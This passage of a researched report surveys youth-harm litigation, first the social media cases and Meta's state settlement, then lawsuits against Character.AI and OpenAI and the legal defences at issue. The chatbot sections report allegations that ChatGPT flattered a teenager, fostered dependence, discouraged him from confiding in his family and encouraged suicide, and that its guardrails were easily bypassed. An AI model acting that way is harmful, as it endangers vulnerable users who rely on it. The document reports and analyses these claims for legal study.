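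The companies won some important early rulings. In 2023 Gonzalez Rogers ruled on each feature separately. She let families sue over poor parental controls and age checks, but held that Section 230 barred their product claims over missing time limits and overnight blocks, because a company could fix those only by publishing less. She later dismissed the claims against Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, personally. In Los Angeles, Kuhl dismissed the school districts' claims in 2024, although Gonzalez Rogers allowed many similar claims a few months later.

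### K.G.M. v. Meta

The first family case to reach a jury was that of a 20-year-old Californian known in court as K.G.M. She said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine and had become addicted, and that the apps had worsened her depression and her feelings about her body. Snap and TikTok settled with her before the trial, which opened in Los Angeles early in 2026.

Most of the argument was about causation. K.G.M. had to show that the apps' design was a substantial factor in her illness, but not that it was the only one. The defence pointed to her difficult home life and argued that her troubles would have existed without Instagram. Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist who treats addiction, testified for K.G.M. that social media can be addictive. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, disagreed. When K.G.M.'s lawyer asked him about a day she had spent 16 hours on the app,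 he called it "problematic use" rather than addiction.

On 25 March the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. It awarded $3 million in compensation, for which it held Meta 70 percent responsible, and another $3 million to punish the two companies. Google, which owns YouTube, said it would appeal.

Six million dollars is a trivial amount for either company. The verdict mattered because thousands of other plaintiffs had cases pending, and it showed that a jury could hear about a plaintiff's troubled childhood and still hold the apps partly responsible. But a plaintiff with less evidence of heavy use might well lose.

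### New Mexico's two-stage case

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 after his investigators set up accounts posing as children. He alleged that the accounts had received sexual material and approaches from adults, and that the company had misled the public about how safe its apps were. Under the state's Unfair Practices Act, he did not have to prove that Instagram had made any particular child ill, so the argument that dominated K.G.M.'s trial mattered much less.

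On 24 March, the day before the Los Angeles verdict, a Santa Fe jury found 75,000 violations and imposed $375 million in penalties, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). That works out at $5,000 per violation. Meta said it would appeal.

A judge then decided the second part of the case, Torrez's claim of public nuisance, without a jury. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, and a court can order the defendant to repair it. On 6 August the judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million towards that repair and to limit under-18s' accounts to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. Together with the sum from the first part of the case, that makes $942 million, which is why EPIC, a privacy group, refers to a judgment of nearly $1 billion.

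### The school case that never reached a jury

The first federal bellwether was supposed to test a third kind of claim. Breathitt County's school district in Kentucky wanted the companies to pay for what students' social media use had cost its schools. The Next Web's *Snap, YouTube, and TikTok settle school addiction lawsuit* reported that those three companies settled first, leaving Meta to face a June trial alone. Meta then settled as well. The plaintiffs' lawyers told Fortune (2026) that 1,200 other school districts still had cases pending. A Breathitt verdict could have been very expensive for the companies or very useful to them in those cases, but the settlements prevented one.

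### Eight days in Oakland

The state case began in 2021, when the *Wall Street Journal* published leaked internal research suggesting that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers, especially girls. A bipartisan group of attorneys general opened an investigation, and 29 states sued in 2023 (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). They accused Meta of designing features to addict children, hiding the risks, and collecting data on under-13s without their parents' consent, which the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act forbids.

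In June 2026 Gonzalez Rogers refused to decide the case in Meta's favour without a trial. She found real factual disputes over deception, harmful design and what Meta knew about its under-13 users, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). She also ruled that, if the privacy law applied, Meta had not met that law's notice and consent requirements.

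California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial first, on 18 August. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the company had consistently put profits before safety. A week later the states showed a 2023 slide deck about responding to regulation to Francesco Fogu, an Instagram design director who had co-written it. One slide read, "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine," according to *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (Daily Journal, 2026). Fogu said he did not remember writing it.

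The judge received the settlement at six the next morning and approved it that day. She worried about ways around the parental controls and about teenagers whose parents couldn't or wouldn't supervise them, but said she would not prolong such a complicated case "for a tweak".

When Meta settled, Zuckerberg was due to testify, and the company had told the court that penalties could theoretically reach $1.4 trillion, a figure that legal experts told Ortutay was unlikely, if not impossible. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, credited the settlement to the evidence emerging at trial and a bill pending in California. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The two sides had been negotiating for more than two years, so the trial probably affected the date and amount of the settlement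 more than the decision to seek one.

### $17.1 billion or $18 billion?

News reports gave totals ranging from $16.7 billion to $18 billion, and each figure has a basis. The table below uses the amounts that PPC Land took from the settlement's exhibits. These amounts cover 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories.

| Payment | Guaranteed | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Ten instalments to the states and territories | $11.66 billion | $5.02 billion |
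| Separate complaints over Facebook data shared with outside companies | $0.46 billion | none |
| States' investigation and legal costs | $0.08 billion | none |
| Total | $12.19 billion | $5.02 billion |

The deal's instalments add up to $16.7 billion, the figure the *Daily Journal* gives, and all the payments together come to $17.2 billion. The states announced up to $17.1 billion, with a floor of $12.1 billion, and those numbers fit if the reimbursement of legal costs is excluded. Texas negotiated a separate deal for more than $1 billion, which brings the total to roughly $18 billion, as JURIST explains. Meta (2026) also counts Texas, so its announcement mentions 52 attorneys general rather than 51. Florida and New Mexico are in neither deal.

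Nearly half a billion dollars of the headline sum settles complaints that grew out of the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data. That portion is therefore unrelated to children.

The first guaranteed instalment, about $1.17 billion, was due by 26 September 2026, and the rest are due each January from 2027. California gets at least $1.5 billion. Minnesota gets between $214 million and $307 million, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026). The agreement lists suitable uses for the money, such as crisis lines and youth mental health programmes, but doesn't require them. Unlike the tobacco payments, the instalments don't shrink if people use the product less, so the states have no financial reason to want teenagers on Instagram. The guaranteed total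 is about 6 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue.

### The money that depends on rivals

Meta pays the remaining $5 billion only if its competitors accept similar limits. Meta named TikTok and YouTube in its announcement, but the agreement also requires Snap to adopt the limits. Each of the three can meet this condition by signing a binding commitment with a state, by becoming subject to a law that requires the same measures, or by adopting them voluntarily and getting an independent auditor to certify them. Any large new social media platform would also have to comply.

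The agreement's second condition is that rivals with annual profits above $10 billion must owe the states at least as much as Meta's conditional payments. Snap's profits have never come close to that threshold. The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) interpreted Meta as saying that TikTok and YouTube would split a matching sum, but PPC Land describes the agreement as applying the test to each company. Both conditions apply state by state, and a state that never meets them loses its share for good.

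The tobacco settlement relied on a model law to address competitors that had not joined it, whereas Meta's settlement gives the states a $5 billion incentive to pursue its rivals. It also discourages lenient deals with those rivals, because a state that settles with TikTok, YouTube or Snap on softer terms must soften Meta's terms to match. Gonzalez Rogers doubted that the conditions would ever be met, since the other companies were not part of the case. The parties answered that several states had suits pending against those companies or were working on legislation.

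### What changes for teenagers

By default, anyone under 18 will get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and Meta will block both apps from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can loosen either limit. Meta must mute notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours, hide like counts, and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It must also interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day. It has agreed to answer at least 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.

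The two-hour limit does not cover messaging or videos of at least 22 minutes, so a teenager who has run out of time on short clips can still watch a long video. Meta is not allowed to suggest this to the user. The company must also try to identify teenagers who open second accounts, and count the time they spend on all their accounts together.

These limits work only if Meta knows which users are teenagers. Within a year it must check the age of every user in the settling states, and the agreement sets maximum error rates. A commercial age check may mistake no more than 3 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds for adults, and no more than 10 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds. The agreement allows higher error rates at first for Meta's own methods. If a user's age is still unchecked after 14 days, Meta must treat them as a teenager, whatever birthday they entered. These terms are far more precise than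 the tobacco companies' general promise not to target the young.

If the rivals join, the daily limit drops to one hour per app and the overnight block lengthens to run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Officials presented this as halving the daily limit, but a teenager who uses both apps could still spend two hours on them. If the rivals don't join, the daily limit and the overnight block expire after five years, although most of the other obligations last ten.

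Teenagers will also be able to choose a chronological feed that shows only the accounts they follow. Meta must offer them this every 90 days but need not make it the default. Swift and Dinzeo observed in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice* (2026) that the deal could leave the company's core recommendation business largely intact. That seems right, because the states limited how long teenagers can use the recommendation system but did little about how it chooses what to show them.

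Still, they obtained more than a court might have given them. Gonzalez Rogers had ruled in 2023 that the families' product claims could not cover the time limit or the overnight block.

### Who checks, and what the states gave up

An independent auditor will review whether Meta keeps its promises. Meta and a bipartisan committee of attorneys general choose the auditor together, and Meta pays. The auditor can see internal data, documents and systems and can question staff, though Meta may withhold legally privileged material. If an audit finds a serious gap, Meta must write a plan to fix it and get the auditor's approval. The public will see only a summary of each annual report, and the first is due in late 2027 at the earliest.

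The audit does not cover Meta's promise not to make misleading statements about its safety features. A state can enforce that promise only if a majority of the six attorneys general's offices on the committee authorises it, and Meta must get 30 days' notice first. That is disappointing for anyone who hopes to hold AI companies to their safety claims.

In return, the states dropped all claims, known or unknown, arising from the conduct they had alleged. They kept the right to bring criminal cases and most antitrust cases, and to pursue certain investigations that Colorado's attorney general listed in a letter the day before the judge approved the deal. Families and school districts gave up no claims and their suits continue, but they can't sue Meta for breaking the agreement. The agreement also sets no legal standard of care for other states.

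### What the documents revealed

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, supplied the internal research that the *Wall Street Journal* published in 2021. One slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Meta objected that the figure covered only girls who already felt bad about their bodies, and that it recorded their beliefs about Instagram's effect rather than a measured effect. Both objections are fair, but the states were also accusing Meta of deception, and the research mattered to that claim because what Meta had told the public differed from what its own researchers were reporting.

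Discovery then produced much more evidence. In a brief that became public in November 2025, lawyers for the school districts described Project Mercury, a study Meta ran with the research firm Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The lawyers alleged that Meta shelved the project and withheld the results, and they quoted an employee who compared staying silent to what tobacco companies had done. Meta said it stopped the study because the method was flawed. The method did have a weakness, because participants knew they had given up Facebook and may have expected to feel better.

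The same brief quoted Instagram's former head of safety, who testified that when she joined, an account could break the rules on sexual solicitation 16 times before Meta suspended it. Meta said it had since changed that policy. This kind of evidence may be more damaging than any survey because jurors can understand it without statistics.

EPIC notes that the states relied heavily on Meta's internal research and messages. As in the tobacco cases, investigators learned what to look for from a leak, then obtained further evidence through compulsory disclosure. PPC Land's detailed account of the settlement mentions no public archive like those Minnesota won from the tobacco companies and from Juul, so researchers may have to rely on what came out in court filings and at trial.

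### Does social media actually harm adolescents?

Researchers still disagree about whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, whereas by the time the states sued the tobacco companies, scientists agreed that smoking caused cancer. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since about 2012. The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in a *Nature* review of the book that most of the evidence is correlational, and that young people who are already struggling may use the apps more.

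Part of the dispute is about how strong the link is between social media and adolescents' well-being. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being. Haidt, Jean Twenge and others objected that the analysis grouped social media with television and other screens, and that the link was stronger for girls who used social media heavily.

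Experiments and natural experiments give better evidence of cause, and several have found harm. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) used the fact that Facebook reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, and found that students' mental health worsened after it arrived. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks and measured a small improvement in well-being, about 0.09 standard deviations. But the people studied were adults and college students, and the service they used was quite unlike today's Instagram. In *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024), a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the literature and saw potential for harm, but concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level.

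A small average effect is compatible with serious harm to a minority, and a jury only has to decide about one person. That helps plaintiffs like K.G.M., but her verdict is weak evidence about teenagers in general. The states had an easier task because they could win by proving deception, without settling the scientific question.

If heavy use is mostly a symptom of distress, a two-hour limit will do less than the attorneys general hope. The settlement could help researchers find out whether it is, by producing data on millions of teenagers whose use changes at the same time. Meta has said it will set up an independent foundation to share such data with researchers if users consent, but PPC Land found no mention of the foundation in the signed agreement.

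### Since August

Two days after the settlement, YouTube, TikTok and Snap had not said whether they would match it, according to *TikTok, YouTube, Snap hold key to ultimate success of US states' deal* (Swift, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, acknowledged that the deal's success could be judged by whether it sets an industry standard or changes only one company.

The three companies have reasons to settle eventually. A coalition of attorneys general is suing TikTok, New York City is suing all three, and thousands of private suits remain, as Engadget's *Legal experts say Meta's settlement puts YouTube, TikTok and Snap on notice* reported. Texas was due to take TikTok to trial in autumn 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture*. The next federal bellwether trial, another test of the private and school cases, is scheduled for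 February 2027. However, in August the Justice Department asked a court to lift a 2019 children's privacy order against TikTok, after the company paid $400 million.

Meta is also due to introduce the interruptions and the chronological feed in late December 2026, and the time limit and overnight block about two months later. If teenagers respond by moving to other apps, some may start talking to AI chatbots. The agreement does not provide for that, because its definition of a new competitor, whose arrival could affect both the limits and the $5 billion, excludes products that are mainly chatbots.

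## The lawsuits over harm to minors from AI chatbots

The lawsuits against chatbot companies are years behind those against Meta. The best-known chatbot case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, settled before trial, and most others are still in pretrial stages. The public therefore knows about these children's conversations mainly from the plaintiffs' complaints, much of which the companies dispute.

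### Garcia and the other families who sued Character.AI

Character.AI is an app where people talk with chatbots that play fictional characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after using the app for months. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind it, Character Technologies, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. She alleged that the company had made its characters seem human, let them hold sexual conversations with children, and released them without adequate safeguards.

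Google was the only frontier developer in the case, and its role was indirect. Shazeer and De Freitas had worked on conversational AI at Google before leaving to start their own company in 2021. In August 2024 Google rehired them and licensed the start-up's technology in a deal that press reports valued at about $2.7 billion. Garcia argued that Google had contributed to a product it knew to be dangerous. Google replied that the two companies were separate and that it had never designed or run the app. In May 2025 the judge declined, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech and let most of the claims go ahead, including those against Google.

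In January 2026 the defendants told the court they had agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and with families in Texas, Colorado and New York. They did not disclose the terms, so outsiders can't tell how much Google contributed or whether the families won any promise about the product. Character.AI had already barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in November 2025. Tech Justice Law, which represents Garcia, still listed her case as active in February, probably because an agreement in principle doesn't end a case until the parties finish the paperwork.

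ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of tort lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) counted five product-liability suits against Character.AI and Google by November 2025, so the January agreement seems to have resolved most of the family cases then on file. It set no precedent and, as far as outsiders can tell, made no internal documents public. Its main legacy may be the way plaintiffs write complaints. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) observes that they now target a chatbot's guardrails, default settings and marketing, so that the case looks like a dispute over a defective product rather than over speech.

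### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025. Their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), calls the case the first wrongful-death suit against the company. The parents allege that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, made their son dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family, and eventually encouraged him to act on those thoughts and told him how. They claim wrongful death, defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair competition.

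In their complaint, the Raines blame ChatGPT's design. Lawyers for seven other plaintiffs later listed the design choices at issue in both their suits and the Raines': ChatGPT stored intimate details from past conversations, imitated human empathy, flattered users and agreed with them, kept prompting them to continue, and was available at any hour. Most of these features are also reasons people like ChatGPT, so OpenAI will have many benefits to cite if the case depends on whether the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

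The Raines also accuse OpenAI of rushing GPT-4o to market, and Florida makes the same accusation in more detail in its own suit. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation to about a week so that it could launch a day before a Google announcement, and that it overruled safety staff who wanted more time. Of all the allegations in the youth suits, this one is the most closely related to the practices behind catastrophic risk, because a company that rushes its safety tests may miss other dangers too.

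OpenAI denies responsibility. Its answer has received little coverage, and this outline comes from *MAJOR REPORT — OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuits Over ChatGPT’s Safety Failures*, an anonymous summary of an Ars Technica article. OpenAI argues that Adam broke its terms of use, which forbid discussing self-harm, that his chat logs, which are under seal, show he had struggled for years, and that he ignored more than 100 warnings to seek help.

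The first argument looks weak, since a maker has to allow for foreseeable misuse, and a company can easily foresee that a distressed teenager will ignore the terms of use. The second is more serious, because the parents must prove that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in their son's death. The warnings could help either side. OpenAI can present them as a safeguard that worked, while the parents can ask why the conversations went on when the danger was plain enough to trigger 100 warnings.

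### How the San Francisco cases came together

Seven more suits against OpenAI were filed in California courts on a single day in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager (Fortune, 2025). The teenager, Amaurie Lacey, was 17. His father wants damages and an injunction, according to Tech Justice Law, which filed the suits with Matthew Bergman's firm, the Social Media Victims Law Center.

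The same lawyers then asked the courts to put all seven cases and the Raines' case before one judge. California calls this a Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding. It combines cases from different counties, roughly as multidistrict litigation does for federal cases. The lawyers argued that the cases involved the same defendants, the same product and probably the same defences, and that separate judges might rule inconsistently.

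OpenAI supported the request. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which is suing for the estate of an 83-year-old woman killed by her son. Edelson represents both the Raines and the bank. The Raines had reason to object because their case was more than two months ahead of the others and would now have to move at the group's pace. OpenAI had an incentive to slow the case down and had separately asked for a pause.

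Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026 and joined twelve cases, four of which came after the original petition. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) also paused all twelve until a permanent judge took over. During the pause, the parties could not file discovery motions or contest the complaints, but they still had to try to settle existing document disputes among themselves.

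In August the permanent judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed four lead lawyers, one liaison and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, and warned them to work together "without undue disagreement or delay", according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft is also a defendant in the proceeding.

The group has grown quickly. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put it at 33 cases on 1 December. An official tally might differ by a few from this one local outlet's count, but the figure is plausible. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reported that Tech Justice Law alone had filed about sixteen suits against OpenAI in California by mid-October.

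Cases about minors are a small part of this litigation, at least three of the 33 and perhaps several more. Raine and Lacey are the only two among the eight cases in the original petition. A third concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. Many of the other plaintiffs are adults who say that ChatGPT reinforced their delusions, or the families of adults who died. The teenagers' families will therefore depend on rulings made largely in adults' cases, and the first bellwether trial might not involve a minor.

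Habib's case differs from Raine in ways that could matter. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT steered him, unprompted, into bleak philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. Tech Justice Law (2026) describes him as a healthy boy with no history of mental illness and reports that a police investigation found no cause in his family or emotional life. If that account holds up, OpenAI can't easily argue, as it does about Adam Raine, that his troubles began long before he used ChatGPT. The conversations also took place in early 2026, after OpenAI had introduced parental controls, so the case calls those safeguards into question.

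Schulman still has to address whether ChatGPT is a product, as the families argue, or a service, as OpenAI argues. Discovery and the choice of bellwether cases would normally follow. The plaintiffs' lead lawyers were only appointed in August, so a trial in Raine or any of the other cases is probably some way off.

In one other private case, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action in federal court in California on 13 October 2026, alleging that OpenAI collected children's information without permission. The case could cover far more children than all the injury cases together, because children need not have been physically harmed to be included.

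### Kentucky and Florida

Kentucky was the first state to sue over chatbots, after families had already done so. Its suit against Character Technologies, filed early in 2026, alleges that the app's human-like design and inadequate safeguards exposed minors to physical and mental harm. The suit relies on state consumer-protection and privacy laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Garcia's settlement doesn't resolve the case because Kentucky was not a party to that settlement.

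Florida followed on 1 June with the first state suit against OpenAI. The suit also names Altman personally. Five of its ten counts use Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The others are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn and fraudulent misrepresentation. The state wants damages, an injunction and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

Much of Florida's complaint against OpenAI concerns minors. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to children while hiding serious risks, and of causing addiction and cognitive harm. To support its deception counts, the state cites LinkedIn advertisements that promised parents "always-on teen safety protections". It also alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13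 use ChatGPT, that OpenAI collects their data without asking their parents, and that the free version does not check anyone's age.

That last practice, if Florida can prove it, would breach the federal children's privacy law that also featured in the case against Meta. Florida argues that breaking the federal rule is an unfair practice under state law. It brings no federal claim, which may help it keep the case in a Florida court.

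Some of the evidence in Florida's complaint is thin. The complaint cites a survey in which about 15 percent of teenage chatbot users reported that a chatbot had encouraged them towards risky behaviour or self-harm. The question covered chatbots in general and the answers were self-reported, so they can't establish what ChatGPT did or what resulted from it. The advertisements and the missing age checks are better evidence, because a jury can compare them directly with OpenAI's promises.

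### Ten states against OpenAI

The eight states that sued on 14 October share their lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical. They mainly accuse OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe when it was harmful, and several complaints stress what the company told parents. Bernard and Hendrix list the shared claims about children. OpenAI allegedly designed ChatGPT to flatter users and mimic emotion to make them depend on it, gave the app an age rating of 12 or 13 that made it look suitable for teenagers, built guardrails that are easy to bypass, and collected children's data without proper consent. The states also allege that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide and violence and given dangerous medical advice, to adults as well as children.

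Oregon sued separately on 17 November, in Multnomah County. Its complaint focuses on young people more than the others do. It alleges that OpenAI requires parental consent for users aged 13 to 17 but often fails to confirm that a parent has given it. It also alleges that teenagers can easily bypass the protections in ChatGPT for Teens, the version OpenAI launched in August, and that this version failed to alert parents when a young user asked about suicide, eating disorders or other risky topics. Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*, adds the allegation that the chatbot's human-like manner makes children emotionally dependent on it.

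Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, told OPB that no particular incident in Oregon led to the state's suit against OpenAI (*Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens*, 2026). The state doesn't need one for a deception claim. It is asking for at least $2.035 billion.

The table lists the laws and the main points about minors in each state's suit. It draws on Bernard and Hendrix and on Carolino's *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (2026).

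| State | Defendant | Laws | Points about minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Character Technologies | Consumer-protection, privacy and related laws | Human-like design, inadequate safeguards |
| Florida | OpenAI and Altman | Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act; negligence, product liability and fraud | Marketing to children, addiction, data from under-13s |
| Iowa | OpenAI | Consumer Fraud Act | Deceiving parents; a chatbot that poses as a friend |
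| Kansas | OpenAI | Consumer Protection Act | Harming children and deceiving parents |
| Nebraska | OpenAI | Consumer Protection Act, Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act, Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act | As Kansas, plus a law on designing for minors |
| West Virginia | OpenAI | Consumer-protection laws | No age verification; no guardrails on suicide or self-harm |
| Montana | OpenAI | Consumer-protection and privacy laws | The shared claims, with a privacy claim over data |
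| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho | OpenAI | Consumer-protection laws | The shared claims |
| Oregon | OpenAI | Unlawful Trade Practices Act | Unconfirmed parental consent; weak teen version |

Nebraska's design code was written to protect children. Unlike a deception claim, a design code can require a service to treat minors in a certain way even if the company never promised to. Iowa's separate count about how OpenAI tests its AI agents has little to do with children.

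OpenAI says that its age-specific protections lead the industry and that it wants policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*. It has an interest in saying so, but the Juul cases suggest that it also has a point. West Virginia's attorney general, JB McCuskey, claimed that OpenAI has no age verification and no guardrails at all on conversations about suicide. That claim is hard to reconcile with the parental controls OpenAI already offers, or with the warnings it says Adam Raine received. Oregon's allegation that the protections exist but don't work well is easier to defend.

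These state cases are all at an early stage. The states that sued Meta together did so in one federal court, where a single judge could rule on all their claims. The ten suits against OpenAI are in ten different state courts, where the federal procedure for combining cases doesn't apply. OpenAI may have to argue the same points ten times, and a loss in any one state would encourage the others. But if the first ruling favored OpenAI, it could weaken the other states' cases.

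More states may sue. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI for records on advertising, how it keeps users engaged, ChatGPT's sycophancy and its treatment of minors, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. OpenAI says it is cooperating. By comparison, the states' investigation of Meta took two years to lead to a lawsuit.

### Which developers have escaped so far

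OpenAI is the defendant in almost all of these cases. The claims against Google involving minors have come through Character.AI, although the family of a 36-year-old man is suing Google over its own chatbot, Gemini. Microsoft is in the San Francisco proceeding because of its ties to OpenAI. None of the suits described above names Anthropic or xAI, and Meta's legal trouble over children has come mainly from its social networks. These three companies may still have been sued over a chatbot's harm to a minor, since no complete list of state-court filings exists, but any such case has attracted far less attention than the ones against OpenAI.

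Regulators have scrutinized more companies than plaintiffs have sued. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven chatbot companies, including Meta, Snap and xAI, to explain how they protect children. In December a coalition of 42 states sent a warning letter to OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google.

The simplest explanation for OpenAI's position is how many people use ChatGPT. The plaintiffs' petition in San Francisco cites a March 2025 estimate that about 72 percent of chatbot users had tried it, and OpenAI's figure of more than 700 million weekly users that August. With so many users, even a very rare harm will injure some teenagers, and some of their parents will sue. OpenAI also allows users from the age of 13 and advertises its protections to parents, and attorneys general can challenge those claims. Anthropic restricts its Claude app to adults and earns much of its money from businesses,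 so it has fewer young users and has made fewer promises about them.

Exposure to these suits therefore depends on how many children use a company's product and has little to do with a model's capacity for mass harm. Character Technologies, the first company in court, is not a frontier developer. A developer that sold only to businesses, or kept its most capable model for its own researchers, would have almost no teenage users who could be harmed, however dangerous the model was. A company could also reduce its exposure by keeping minors out, as Character.AI largely did.

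## The legal defences that decide whether a case goes forward

A family suing a chatbot company over a death usually has to defeat a motion to dismiss before it can see the company's internal documents. The companies' main defences are that a chatbot is not a product, that Section 230 or the constitutional right to free speech protects its output, that something else caused the death, and that the user agreed to settle disputes outside court. Some of these defences would end a case, while others would only remove particular claims.

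Judges have ruled on several of these defences in the social media cases but on few in chatbot cases. The fullest chatbot ruling came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), when Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Megan Garcia's claims go ahead. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the chatbot's messages went to Garcia's son, Sewell, rather than to Garcia herself. The ruling allowed Garcia to try to prove her remaining claims but made no finding about what Character.AI had done.

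OpenAI does not appear to have received even that kind of ruling in the San Francisco cases. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) still treated it as an open question whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible. In April, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause or dismiss a suit against OpenAI by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. OpenAI had argued that the suit overlapped with a state case, in which First County Bank is suing over the mother's death. Seeborg refused because he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective or whether any of OpenAI's other defences would work, although the headline of Courthouse News'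 *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* (2026) could suggest otherwise.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability applies only to products. The legal guide that Florida courts follow gives solid objects as examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts have usually refused to treat words and ideas as products, and have rejected strict liability claims over Dungeons & Dragons books and a violent video game.

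Character.AI argued that its app was a service. OpenAI similarly calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If a judge agreed, families would lose their strict-liability claims but could still sue for negligence.

Conway treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims were about the app's design, but not where they were about the ideas its characters expressed. She relied partly on a Florida case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed the Lyft app for distracting the driver. The judge in that case had accepted that the app was a product because the complaint was about how it worked rather than any message in it.

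Garcia's complaints about design included the lack of an age check, the lack of any way to report a problem, and characters that imitated human habits such as stuttering. Her complaints about content included sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. But design and content are hard to separate in a chatbot. Flattery, for example, may result from how a company trained its model, but a user encounters it only as words. Conway reasoned that Sewell's harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. That reasoning would let a plaintiff turn almost any complaint about content into one about design, and another judge might not accept it.

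Judges in the social media cases have also disagreed about whether a platform is a product. In *Jacobs v. Meta*, in March 2023, a California state judge found that Facebook was more like a service. Later that year, Judge Gonzalez Rogers compared individual features of the platforms to physical goods and let some product claims continue. Neither ruling binds Judge Schulman in San Francisco.

Even if ChatGPT is a product, the families must show that its design is defective. National Law Review points out that this may be difficult when they have to identify a better design, because developers can't trace a particular answer to specific code. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why a model chooses one word over another. Families can partly avoid this problem by proposing simpler changes, such as checking ages or ending a conversation when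 a user seems to be in danger.

Conway's ruling on Google could matter to any frontier developer that supplies models to other companies. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to Character.AI's model and provided the computing power it needed. Conway accepted that this could make Google liable as the maker of a defective component.

The judge also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI, a claim that requires showing Google actually knew of the wrongdoing. Garcia's evidence included research by Google staff into the dangers of LaMDA, an earlier chatbot model that Google had refused to release publicly, citing its safety policies. A developer that studies its model's dangers may therefore be creating evidence that it knew about them.

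### Section 230 and text that a model writes

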